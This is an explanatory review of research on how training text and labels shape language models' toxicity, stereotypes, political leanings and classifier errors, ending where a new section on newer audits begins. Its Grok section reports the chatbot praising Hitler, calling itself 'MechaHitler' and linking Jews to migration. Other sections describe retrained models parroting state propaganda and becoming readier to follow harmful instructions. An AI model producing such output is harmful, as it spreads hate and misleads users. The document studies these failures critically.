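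Extra training in reasoning can make a model's output more toxic. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, gave 1,200 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts to ordinary assistants and versions trained to reason step by step. On a scale from 0 to 100, expected toxicity was 18 for the ordinary assistants, 31 for versions trained by reinforcement learning and 42 for versions fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. Instructions to avoid toxic language lowered the first two figures to 13 and 21, but the third only to 41. The training aimed to improve reasoning, so the most likely explanation is that it weakened restraints from earlier post-training. These figures can't be compared directly with those for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came from a different measure and an older version of Perspective.

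Kini and colleagues also found that developers' own reports on models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 included no toxicity test of this kind. Even a low toxicity score would not show that a model is unbiased. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, examined the internal activity of several open models and found that a user's gender, race and social class affected how competent the models represented the user to be, even when their answers showed no difference between groups. Directly altering this internal representation changed the answers, including in a hiring task.

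The bias in newer models' output does not always match what word counts in their training text would predict. Gadhia and colleagues had Olmo 3 write stories about workers without specifying the workers' gender. In nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked, the base model made a larger share of the workers women than American employment figures would suggest. Each stage of post-training increased this tendency, and by the last stage the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those of the base model. For an occupation that the base model split evenly, that would mean about 76% women. Yet in the fine-tuning data, most of the 15 occupations they studied closely appeared mainly with men. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% overall, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the shift.

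### Does toxic text cause stereotypes?

Gehman and colleagues showed that toxic text makes a model's language more toxic. Properly testing whether it also makes the model more stereotyped requires training models from scratch on different versions of a corpus. Because this takes a lot of computing, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) used a very small masked model similar to BERT. The model's training corpus has 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, and includes children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Training takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

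Classifiers marked 3.39% of the corpus's sentences as toxic or hateful. Trhlik and colleagues read 200 of the marked sentences and judged that the vast majority were toxic. They then trained the model on three altered versions of the corpus. In the first, Llama 3.3 rewrote the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning, and the researchers discarded the few it could not fix. In the second, they deleted all the toxic sentences. In the third, the control, they deleted the same number of harmless sentences. They measured bias as the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores, and language ability with tests of grammar and basic world knowledge.

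| Change to the corpus | Bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite toxic sentences | Small decrease | Slight gain |
| Delete toxic sentences | Clear decrease | Slight loss |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Less of a decrease than from deleting toxic ones | Same slight loss |

Trhlik and colleagues show the size of each change only in a chart. The control shows that bias did not fall merely because the corpus was smaller. Toxic sentences therefore contributed to the model's stereotypes, even though only about one sentence in 30 was toxic.

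The weak effect of rewriting is harder to explain. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama introduced its own biases into the new sentences. Llama may instead have kept the meaning, as instructed, and turned rude stereotypes into polite ones. The harm would then come from what the sentences claim about people, and removing offensive words would do little good. Deleting toxic sentences may also have helped partly by removing mentions of women and minorities, which are probably more common in toxic sentences than in the random harmless ones used as a control. Deleting harmless sentences about the same groups would test this.

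Toxicity is not the only cause of bias. Male words are twice as common as female words in the corpus, so in another experiment Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of every gendered sentence. This clearly reduced bias, while duplicating random sentences reduced it only a little. The gender-swap training gave similar results when they repeated it with four random starting points. They show no such repeats for the toxicity experiment, so chance may account for some of the difference between its versions.

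There is some reason to expect larger models to behave the same way. Trhlik and colleagues applied six existing methods of reducing bias to both the small model and BERT, and the resulting changes in bias and ability had a correlation of 0.98 between the two models. But those methods adjust a model after training, whereas deleting text changes the data before training. Randomly replacing references to gender and race throughout the corpus is a closer comparison, and it reduced the small model's bias, as it had in an earlier study of RoBERTa.

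Neither check covers a modern chatbot. BERT and RoBERTa are small masked models, and Trhlik and colleagues warn that such models can't serve as proxies for causal ones. Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, and a model trained on that much text might learn the same stereotypes from polite sources even after the toxic ones are removed. Findings also conflict on whether more capable models are more biased. Across 16 standard models, Trhlik and colleagues found that the more capable ones were more stereotyped, whereas OpenAI reported that GPT-3 seemed less prone to bias than its smaller predecessors.

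## Can training text shift a model's opinions and tone?

Researchers can compare a model's stereotypes about nurses with employment figures, but no official figure gives the correct view on immigration. To find out where models' opinions come from, researchers have compared them with the opinions in the training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of open models trained on separate corpora.

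### How much of the text leans left or right?

Ceron and colleagues examined about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3 and between 145,000 and 224,000 from each of five other collections, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where "neutral" included text with no political content. If only one model labelled a document left- or right-leaning, the researchers used that label. If one model labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's label.

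| Text | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Fine-tuning Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Preference training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

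Only about one document in 20 in the pretraining text takes a political side. The post-training text has less political content, but that content is more lopsided. Stereotypes, inclusion and respectful treatment are prominent topics in the example conversations, so some of the "left-leaning" ones may only teach an assistant not to insult people.

The labels are only moderately accurate. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, the two models found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. They did better on 145 political documents from Dolma, finding 81% and 89%. Because they miss more left-leaning text, the true ratios could be higher than those in the table.

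The two models also misclassified neutral text, assigning a side to 14% of the neutral news articles. They must do this far less often on recipes and shop listings, but even a 1% error rate would account for about one in six of the documents they labelled political in Dolma 3. The ratio would then depend partly on which side they wrongly assigned more often.

As a second check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 popular American news sites in the three corpora that record web addresses. Left-leaning sites supplied 80% to 86% of those documents, depending on the corpus. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 sites (79%) were classified as left-leaning.

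### Do models' views match their corpora?

A model could learn from left-leaning text and still not give left-leaning answers. To compare the two, Ceron and colleagues chose eight policy issues and had GPT-5.4 mini decide whether each document supported or opposed a position on each issue. If S documents support a position and O oppose it, the corpus's stance is

(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 to 1. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a stance of 0.59. On tougher law and order, 705 supported and 919 opposed, for a stance of −0.13.

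To measure the models' own stances, they used 239 statements from European voting guides, websites that help people find the party closest to their views. One is a proposal to make childcare free for at least three days a week. They worded each statement in six ways, including its negation, combined each version with 12 instructions, and collected 30 answers to every combination. They then averaged the 2,160 answers per statement on the same scale from −1 to 1.

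The models mostly favoured welfare, environmental protection, minority rights and international cooperation, and opposed free-market economics and spending cuts. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's stances and those of its training text averaged 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

That average combines seven comparisons, five of which involve Olmo 3 at different stages of training. Pythia's correlation was only 0.66 and could have arisen by chance, given how many of its answers were invalid. Each correlation is also based on just eight points. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

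The choice of issues makes a high correlation easy to reach. The left-wing answer is to support the policy on four of the eight issues and to oppose it on the other four, so any left-leaning corpus will tend to correlate with any left-leaning model. Based on RefinedWeb's document counts, a hypothetical model that gave the left-wing answer with equal strength on every issue would have a correlation of 0.91 with that corpus. This is higher than Falcon 2's correlation, even though the hypothetical model learned nothing from RefinedWeb.

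A high correlation between a model's answers and its training corpus doesn't show that the model got its opinions from that corpus either. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997. Given Falcon 2's correlation with RefinedWeb, its answers must also have a correlation of at least 0.84 with the Pile, which it was not trained on.

The labels are another source of uncertainty, because language models assigned them and may share the leanings of the models under study. A model that treats left-wing positions as ordinary would label some of them neutral, which would fit the lower detection rate for left-leaning articles. Ceron and colleagues checked GPT-5.4 mini against 200 documents labelled by people. On average, 78% of the stances it assigned were correct, and it found 84% of those present. The check limits the problem, but one of the two people who labelled the documents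 also co-wrote the paper and settled disagreements between the two.

Olmo 3 already leaned the same way on each issue before any post-training, although more weakly, so its developers' later choices can't be the only source of its opinions. This timing is more informative than the correlation. Ceron and colleagues say their results are not evidence that changing the text would change the model by a proportional amount, which would have to be tested by changing the text.

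### State media in the training text

Feng and colleagues had already made partisan models by further training existing ones on partisan text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues did something similar with government-controlled text. They first searched CulturaX, a public training corpus built from web crawls, for runs of words shared with articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language text. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions.

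The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on additional state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 of them, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, gives an example. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it was, while the retrained model said that China was a democracy.

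This experiment shows that such text can change a model's opinions, but not how much it has changed the opinions of commercial models. That is because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model is influenced more by documents it has seen recently, and in ordinary pretraining the same 6,400 articles would be scattered among billions of others.

The evidence for commercial models is indirect. When given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time. This was at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text, which suggests that they had trained on state media articles. Waight and colleagues also asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing their source and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases.

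The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers also tested models on 37 countries, each with a language spoken mostly within its borders. In countries with less press freedom, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English, but there was little difference where the press was free. They later repeated the tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, with similar results.

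Censorship is a plausible explanation, because it removes criticism from the web before crawlers can collect it. But some countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan, also have little text online in their own language, and developers may do less post-training in that language. Either could affect the answers. The Chinese experiment makes the training-text explanation more likely, but nobody has repeated it for the other countries.

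State media is also filtered, since officials check it before it appears. A model card that attributes bias to unedited posts would give readers no reason to expect this kind of slant.

### What popular tweets did to four models

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, ran a similar experiment with social-media posts but looked at ability and tone instead of political opinion. They further trained four finished assistants, all small Llama and Qwen models, on either "junk" or control Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023.

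They defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered any post shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none of these reactions. The second covered any post that GPT-4o mini judged superficial or attention-seeking, such as a conspiracy theory or clickbait. Its judgements agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time. After training on the tweets, they briefly fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers.

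The results for Llama 3 under the first definition are below. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the model in the "no tweets" column received the same fine-tuning as the others.

| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | No tweets | Control posts | Short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
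| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

The clearest result is the loss of reasoning ability, which grew steadily as the share of junk rose from 20% to 100%. In most wrong answers, the model had responded without reasoning first. The damage was smaller under the second definition. The science score was 67.7 after training on junk posts and 76.6 after control posts, while the risk of following harmful instructions hardly differed.

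Short posts might simply teach a model to write short answers, so Xing and colleagues also tested length and popularity separately. Length explains much of the damage, but not all of it. Popular posts lowered the science score by 16.6 points compared with unpopular ones, and short posts lowered it by 10 points compared with long ones. For harmful instructions, short posts raised the risk by 28.6 points and popular posts raised it by 6.4.

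The personality scores are less convincing. The psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the control posts, so much of the change came from training on tweets of any kind. The score also didn't rise steadily with the share of junk. It was 29.4 with half junk, lower than with none, and under the second definition of junk it was 9.3 at 80% and 46.1 at 100%. The scores come from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations, and a model whose answers have become erratic could score high without any consistent change in tone.

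Later training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues gave the junk-trained Llama 3 ten times as many fine-tuning examples and, separately, up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The best results were still 17.3 points below the original model on science questions and 9 points below it on long texts, and the risk of following harmful instructions was 17.4 points higher. With feedback from a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 reasoned before answering about as often as the original model did, but it could not correct itself without that help.

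These repairs were tiny compared with commercial post-training, so they don't show that the damage is permanent. Xing and colleagues also added the tweets to finished assistants, whereas a developer normally mixes social-media text into a huge corpus and trains the assistant afterwards. Their results are therefore most relevant to developers who update an existing model with fresh posts.

### Questionnaires and open questions

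Many studies of models' politics also use multiple-choice questions, often from the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic scale and a social one. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, for example, used it to check whether new conservative chatbots were less liberal than others.

A single answer to such a quiz may reveal little. A model that agrees both that childcare should be free and that it should not be is showing a habit of agreeing rather than an opinion about childcare. Ceron and colleagues included the negation of each statement, so two such answers cancel out to a stance of 0. A researcher who asked each question once would have recorded a definite opinion every time, but even with 2,160 answers per statement, they found no statistically significant stance for Pythia on four of the eight issues, or for Falcon 2 and the base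 version of Olmo 3 on two.

Quizzes also force a model to take a position, which it might not do in conversation. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* argues that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of everyday use and proposes open-ended questions instead.

The *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions in June 2026 and checked whether each answer gave arguments from the left, the right or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

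| Chatbot | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time. On a quiz that forced it to choose, it might have scored about the same as GPT-5.5, although users of the two models would read very different answers. Even Arya, which Gab markets as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones.

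All of these developers presumably trained on much of the same web text, yet the figures range from 7% to 80%. Pretraining may give models a common tendency to lean left, but it clearly doesn't determine what a chatbot says. Grok also took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches the public views of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on that topic.

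Open questions have problems too, because someone must decide which arguments count as left-leaning. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer may be accurate. The result also depends on which questions people ask. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, which is compatible with the *Post*'s 80% because most questions to ChatGPT aren't about politics.

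### Why did Grok praise Hitler?

Grok also answers people who tag it in posts on X. On July 8, 2025, it began to praise Hitler there and call itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a 1992 video game. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that one user asked Grok to pick someone from the last century to handle what Grok called "vile anti-white hate", and it chose Hitler. It also associated Jewish surnames with left-wing extremism.

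Three kinds of text could have caused this. The first is the training text, which included posts from X. The second is the system prompt, the developer's instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The third is the posts Grok was replying to, which the software passed to it along with the user's question.

xAI blamed the last two. It explained that a code update on the night of July 7 had accidentally restored some old instructions, and that these were live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI identified by experiment. They told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. If the earlier posts in a thread were hateful, xAI said, Grok went along with them.

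Others blamed the training text. The Intercept placed the episode in a long series of hateful outbursts by chatbots trained on social media, starting with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. But Microsoft attributed Tay's remarks to users deliberately manipulating it, so Tay is poor evidence about training text. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reports that two weeks before the incident, Musk complained of "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data. He was objecting to answers he disliked, however, and proposed having Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retraining it on the result. After the incident, he said Grok had been too eager to please its users.

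The timing favours xAI's explanation, because pretraining takes far longer than a night and can't explain a change that appeared within hours of the July 7 code update. However, that update was not the only recent change. xAI had announced an improved Grok on July 4 and had told it that same weekend not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

Solomon Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, doubted that instructions alone made Grok praise Hitler. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, published before xAI's full explanation, he argued that a change in training was more likely, because good post-training should prevent such praise whatever the system prompt. Futurism relays a similar account from a person who had worked closely with Grok's models. This person said the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but the version on X seemed to lack controls that developers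 usually add after pretraining.

These explanations are compatible. A model that had never seen antisemitic text would be unlikely to produce such phrases. Weak post-training would leave a model that had seen it able to use them, and the instructions and hateful threads could then prompt it to do so. To find out how much each factor contributed, xAI would have to change one at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same | Result that would support it |
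|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Remove the restored lines | Model and threads | Hateful replies stop |
| Posts in the thread | Replace hateful threads with ordinary ones | Model and instructions | Hateful replies stop |
| Training text | Train a second model without posts from X | Instructions and threads | Hateful replies become rarer |
| Post-training | Add the usual safety training | Pretraining, instructions and threads | Hateful replies become rarer |

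xAI says that it ran the first of these tests, but that test can't rule out the other causes. If removing a line stops the hateful replies, the line was necessary, but other models might have ignored it. Giving the same instructions and threads to another company's chatbot would show whether Grok was unusually easy to set off. The training-text comparison is out of reach for outsiders, because they don't know what xAI trained on.

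Grok 4, which xAI released the next day, raises the same difficulty. When asked to name in one word the group mainly responsible for mass migration to the West, it answered "Jews", according to The Intercept. Because Grok 4 was a different model, this answer could point to a deeper problem than the restored instructions, but it is a single answer, and Grok 4 was also able to search the web. Searching was clearly the cause in another case. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, looked online and found the "MechaHitler" jokes about its predecessor.

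In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, US senators asked xAI what evaluations it had run before the updates of May 14 and July 4, and whether it had seen any warning signs. If Grok had already produced antisemitic replies in those tests, the July 7 code update could not have been the only cause.

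## How does a skewed base model change a hate-speech, misinformation or sentiment classifier?

A platform may delete whatever its hate-speech classifier flags. If the base model's leanings affect those decisions, they can harm people who never see a biased sentence. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, looked for this effect by tracing political bias from a corpus into a base model, and then into the classifiers built on that model.

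### Six political corpora

They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news sites and Reddit, which gave them six corpora of similar size. For news, they used AllSides, which rates American media by political leaning. For Reddit, they used existing lists of left- and right-leaning communities, and treated communities that don't discuss politics as the centre. The Reddit corpora each contain roughly 800,000 to 950,000 posts.

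They also removed posts that a hate-speech classifier had flagged, to avoid creating hateful models. This makes the experiment more informative, because any effect has to come mostly from which subjects people discuss and how, rather than from open abuse.

Feng and colleagues then trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on each corpus and tested the resulting models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass. Its economic and social scores each run from −10 to 10, with left-wing and liberal views negative. RoBERTa can't write an answer, so they added "I ___ with this statement" after each statement and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "support" with those of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply, and another model classified whether the reply agreed with the statement.

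RoBERTa began with a mildly conservative social score of 2.97, and training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved it to −3.03. Most other shifts were much smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and the news corpora changed it by 0.64. News changed the economic score more than Reddit did, by 0.90 points against 0.61, perhaps because newspapers cover the economy more than Reddit users do. More text and longer training did not push RoBERTa to either extreme. These scores have the same weaknesses as all forced-choice quizzes, but the classifier results below don't depend on them.

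### Similar totals, different mistakes

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and the four versions trained on left- or right-leaning text. They used the same labelled examples and settings for all five, so the classifiers differed only in the extra political text used to train their base models. The main hate-speech dataset has about 160,000 texts, 30% of them hateful. The misinformation dataset has about 30,000 texts, roughly half of them false.

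The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on harmful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones. A classifier that labeled every text harmless would score 50%.

| Extra training text | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| None (original RoBERTa) | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.8% | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 88.5% | 86.5% |
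| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.3% | 86.0% |

On one hate-speech dataset, the versions' scores differ by less than half a point, barely more than the variation between repeated runs. On a second, larger dataset, they differ by about one point. Misinformation scores fell more, by 2.8 points, after training on right-leaning Reddit.

The hate-speech classifiers have almost the same overall scores, but they differ more when the results are split by the group that the hate targets. The scores in the next table are consistent with accuracy, the percentage of texts that the classifier labels correctly.

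| Target of the hate | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning versions are better at judging hate against minorities, and right-leaning versions at judging hate against dominant groups. Their results support the claim about minorities fairly well. The evidence for the claim about dominant groups is weaker, because the version trained on right-leaning Reddit had the worst score of all for men and only tied with the left-leaning Reddit version for Christians.

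The gaps between versions are also modest, with the best and worst differing by about one to three points for any one group. Within a single version, the easiest and hardest groups differ by four to six points, so the target of the hate affects the score more than the politics of the extra text does. The group scores have no reported margins of error, and each is based on only part of the test set.

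### Missed hate or false alarms?

The version trained on right-leaning Reddit scores lower for Black people, but the paper's appendix suggests that overlooking racism is not the reason. The appendix reports recall, the share of hateful texts that a classifier finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

| | Left Reddit | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Hate against Black people: recall | 87.0% | 87.4% |
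| Hate against Black people: precision | 80.8% | 76.4% |
| Hate against white people: recall | 75.9% | 73.0% |
| Hate against white people: precision | 75.6% | 82.1% |

Suppose each classifier reads 1,000 texts about Black people and 300 are hateful, the same share as in the whole dataset. The left-Reddit version correctly flags 261 texts and wrongly flags 62. The right-Reddit version correctly flags 262 and wrongly flags 81. They catch almost the same number of hateful texts, but the right-Reddit version raises about 30% more false alarms.

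On texts about white people, the left-Reddit version finds slightly more of the hate than the right-Reddit version but has many more false alarms. Out of 1,000 such texts, the left-Reddit version correctly flags 228 and wrongly flags 73, while the right-Reddit version correctly flags 219 and wrongly flags 48.

The right-Reddit version also had lower precision than the left-Reddit one for Muslims, Jews, women, and Asian, Latino and LGBTQ+ people. Its recall was at least as high for every group except LGBTQ+ people, for whom it was 0.2 points lower. A platform that used the right-Reddit version would therefore mainly delete more harmless posts about these groups, rather than leave more hateful ones up.

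One possible reason is that right-leaning communities mention minorities more often in hostile contexts, even after open hate is removed, so the classifier learns to treat the group's name as a sign of hate. Text from left-leaning communities may have the same effect for white people. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their corpora differ in subject and vocabulary as well as opinion, so the experiment shows that the choice of text changes a classifier's mistakes, but not that political opinions cause the change.

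The misinformation results are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues report that left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN, while right-leaning versions did the opposite. For example, both left-leaning versions accepted a statement by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint that the dataset labels false, while both right-leaning versions classified it as false. The results were reversed for a statement by Donald Trump about record crime. The original RoBERTa classified both statements correctly.

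The precision figures only partly fit this account. The right-Reddit version was more precise than the left-Reddit version on CNN texts, as expected (95.9% against 87.8%), but it was also more precise on Fox News texts (97.4% against 92.7%). Some outlets probably have very few texts in the test. The left-news version scored 96.30% on *National Review*, which matches 26 correct answers out of 27. With so few texts, one more mistake would lower the score by almost four points.

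### Combining the four versions

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose combining the predictions of all four political versions in an ensemble. The ensemble's balanced accuracy was 90.2% on hate speech, compared with 88.8% for the best single version, and 90.9% on misinformation, compared with 88.6%.

They attribute the gain to the variety of political perspectives, but combining several classifiers usually helps anyway because their random mistakes partly cancel out. A fair comparison would combine four copies of the original RoBERTa that differ only in their random starting points, and the paper includes no such test. It also gives no results by group for the ensemble, so the ensemble could be more accurate without being fairer. Running four models also takes more computation, and people may have to settle the cases where the models disagree.

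### Does a person's name change the result?

Feng and colleagues created their political models for the experiment, but Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, tested classifiers that developers already use. These classifiers label tweets by sentiment, emotion, hate or offensiveness, and are built on versions of RoBERTa further trained on tweets. The sentiment classifier had more than four million downloads a month at the time.

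The researchers took 8,891 random English tweets, used software to find people's names, and replaced each name with common ones from a particular country, keeping the person's gender. They made 50 versions of each tweet per country and changed no other words. The table shows how the number of tweets receiving each label changed relative to the original tweets.

| Names from | Positive | Anger | Optimism | Hate |
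|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −4.6% | +2.7% | +0.6% | +23.5% |
| France | −4.0% | −2.5% | −5.1% | +10.5% |
| India | −4.4% | +8.7% | −6.1% | +10.0% |
| Spain | −6.5% | −0.4% | −13.0% | +6.0% |
| Morocco | −5.2% | +60.3% | −33.2% | +2.0% |

Positive labels became less common whichever country the new names came from, so part of the change comes from replacing names at all. Differences between countries are therefore more informative than the individual figures. The largest difference was for anger, with the emotion classifier labelling 60% more tweets angry when they contained Moroccan names but only 3% more with British names.

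The hate classifier flagged more tweets with British names than with Moroccan ones. It could be missing abuse of people with Moroccan names, or raising false alarms about people with British names. Barriere and Cifuentes did not use labelled tweets, so their experiment can't settle which. With British names, the number of tweets flagged as hateful rose by 23.5%, while the number labelled not hateful fell by 0.2%. This implies that the classifier had flagged slightly under 1% of the original tweets, so the increase amounts to only about two extra flags per 1,000 tweets.

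To find out whether the base model was responsible, they measured how surprising it found each version of a tweet. To get this surprise score, a form of what researchers call perplexity, they hid one word at a time and added up the model's losses:

−Σ log P(word | all the other words)

Versions of the same tweet differ only in the name, so a higher surprise score means a less familiar name. Across these versions, the correlation between surprise score and the probability of positive sentiment was −0.14. It was about −0.18 for British and American names and −0.08 for Moroccan ones. The classifier therefore rated tweets with familiar names as slightly more positive.

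A correlation of −0.14 is weak and accounts for only about 2% of the variation. For hate speech the correlation was 0.02, so familiarity explains almost none of the difference between British and Moroccan names. A correlation also doesn't prove that the pretraining text was the cause, because the labelled tweets used for fine-tuning could also have linked certain names with certain feelings.

### Bias from the labels

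A classifier can treat groups unequally even if its base model is not the cause, because it also learns from people's judgements of what is offensive. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined how people make those judgements about text in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans use on social media.

The study used two widely used collections of tweets labelled by paid workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. An existing program estimated from the words in each tweet how likely it was to be in the dialect. That likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

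Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false alarms.

| Tweets wrongly flagged | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| As offensive (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| As abusive (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These gaps are far larger than the ones Feng and colleagues found, though the two experiments measure different things. The classifiers also made the opposite mistake more often with white-aligned English. In the smaller collection, the classifier wrongly labelled 7.9% of tweets in white-aligned English as neither offensive nor hateful, compared with 1.1% of tweets in African American English.

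The false-alarm rates are calculated as if the workers' labels were correct. If workers wrongly marked harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, a classifier that did the same would be counted as correct, so the true false-alarm rate could be even higher. The program that identified the dialect could also be wrong, so Sap and colleagues checked the result by applying the classifiers to 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their own race. Tweets by Black authors were still about 1.5 times as likely as those by white authors to be classed as offensive.

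The classifiers were small neural networks that started from ready-made word vectors, lists of numbers representing word meanings, rather than from a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa. Word vectors also come from large text collections and can carry biases, but the link between dialect and offensiveness was already in the labels.

To test whether the workers' lack of context contributed, Sap and colleagues had new workers label 1,351 tweets under three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told that the dialect could indicate the author's race. The third was instructed to consider the author's likely race. The table covers the tweets in African American English.

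| What workers considered | "Could offend someone" | "Offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Workers rated the same words as less offensive once they thought about who had probably written them. Some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of the workers were white, so a different group might respond differently. The experiment also didn't train a classifier on the new labels to see how much its false alarms would fall.

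Researchers found the same problem in other collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all the classifiers tended to flag African American English more often. Ratings also varied with annotators' attitudes in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), where people whose answers showed more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched these people's ratings better than other people's.

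*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a classifier could learn to associate the dialect with abuse even if every label were correct. The choice of tweets could cause this. The developers of the smaller collection that Sap and colleagues used had searched for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech database. Black users have reclaimed some slurs as friendly words, so such a search brings in many of their tweets for reasons unrelated to hate.

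### What do newer audits find?

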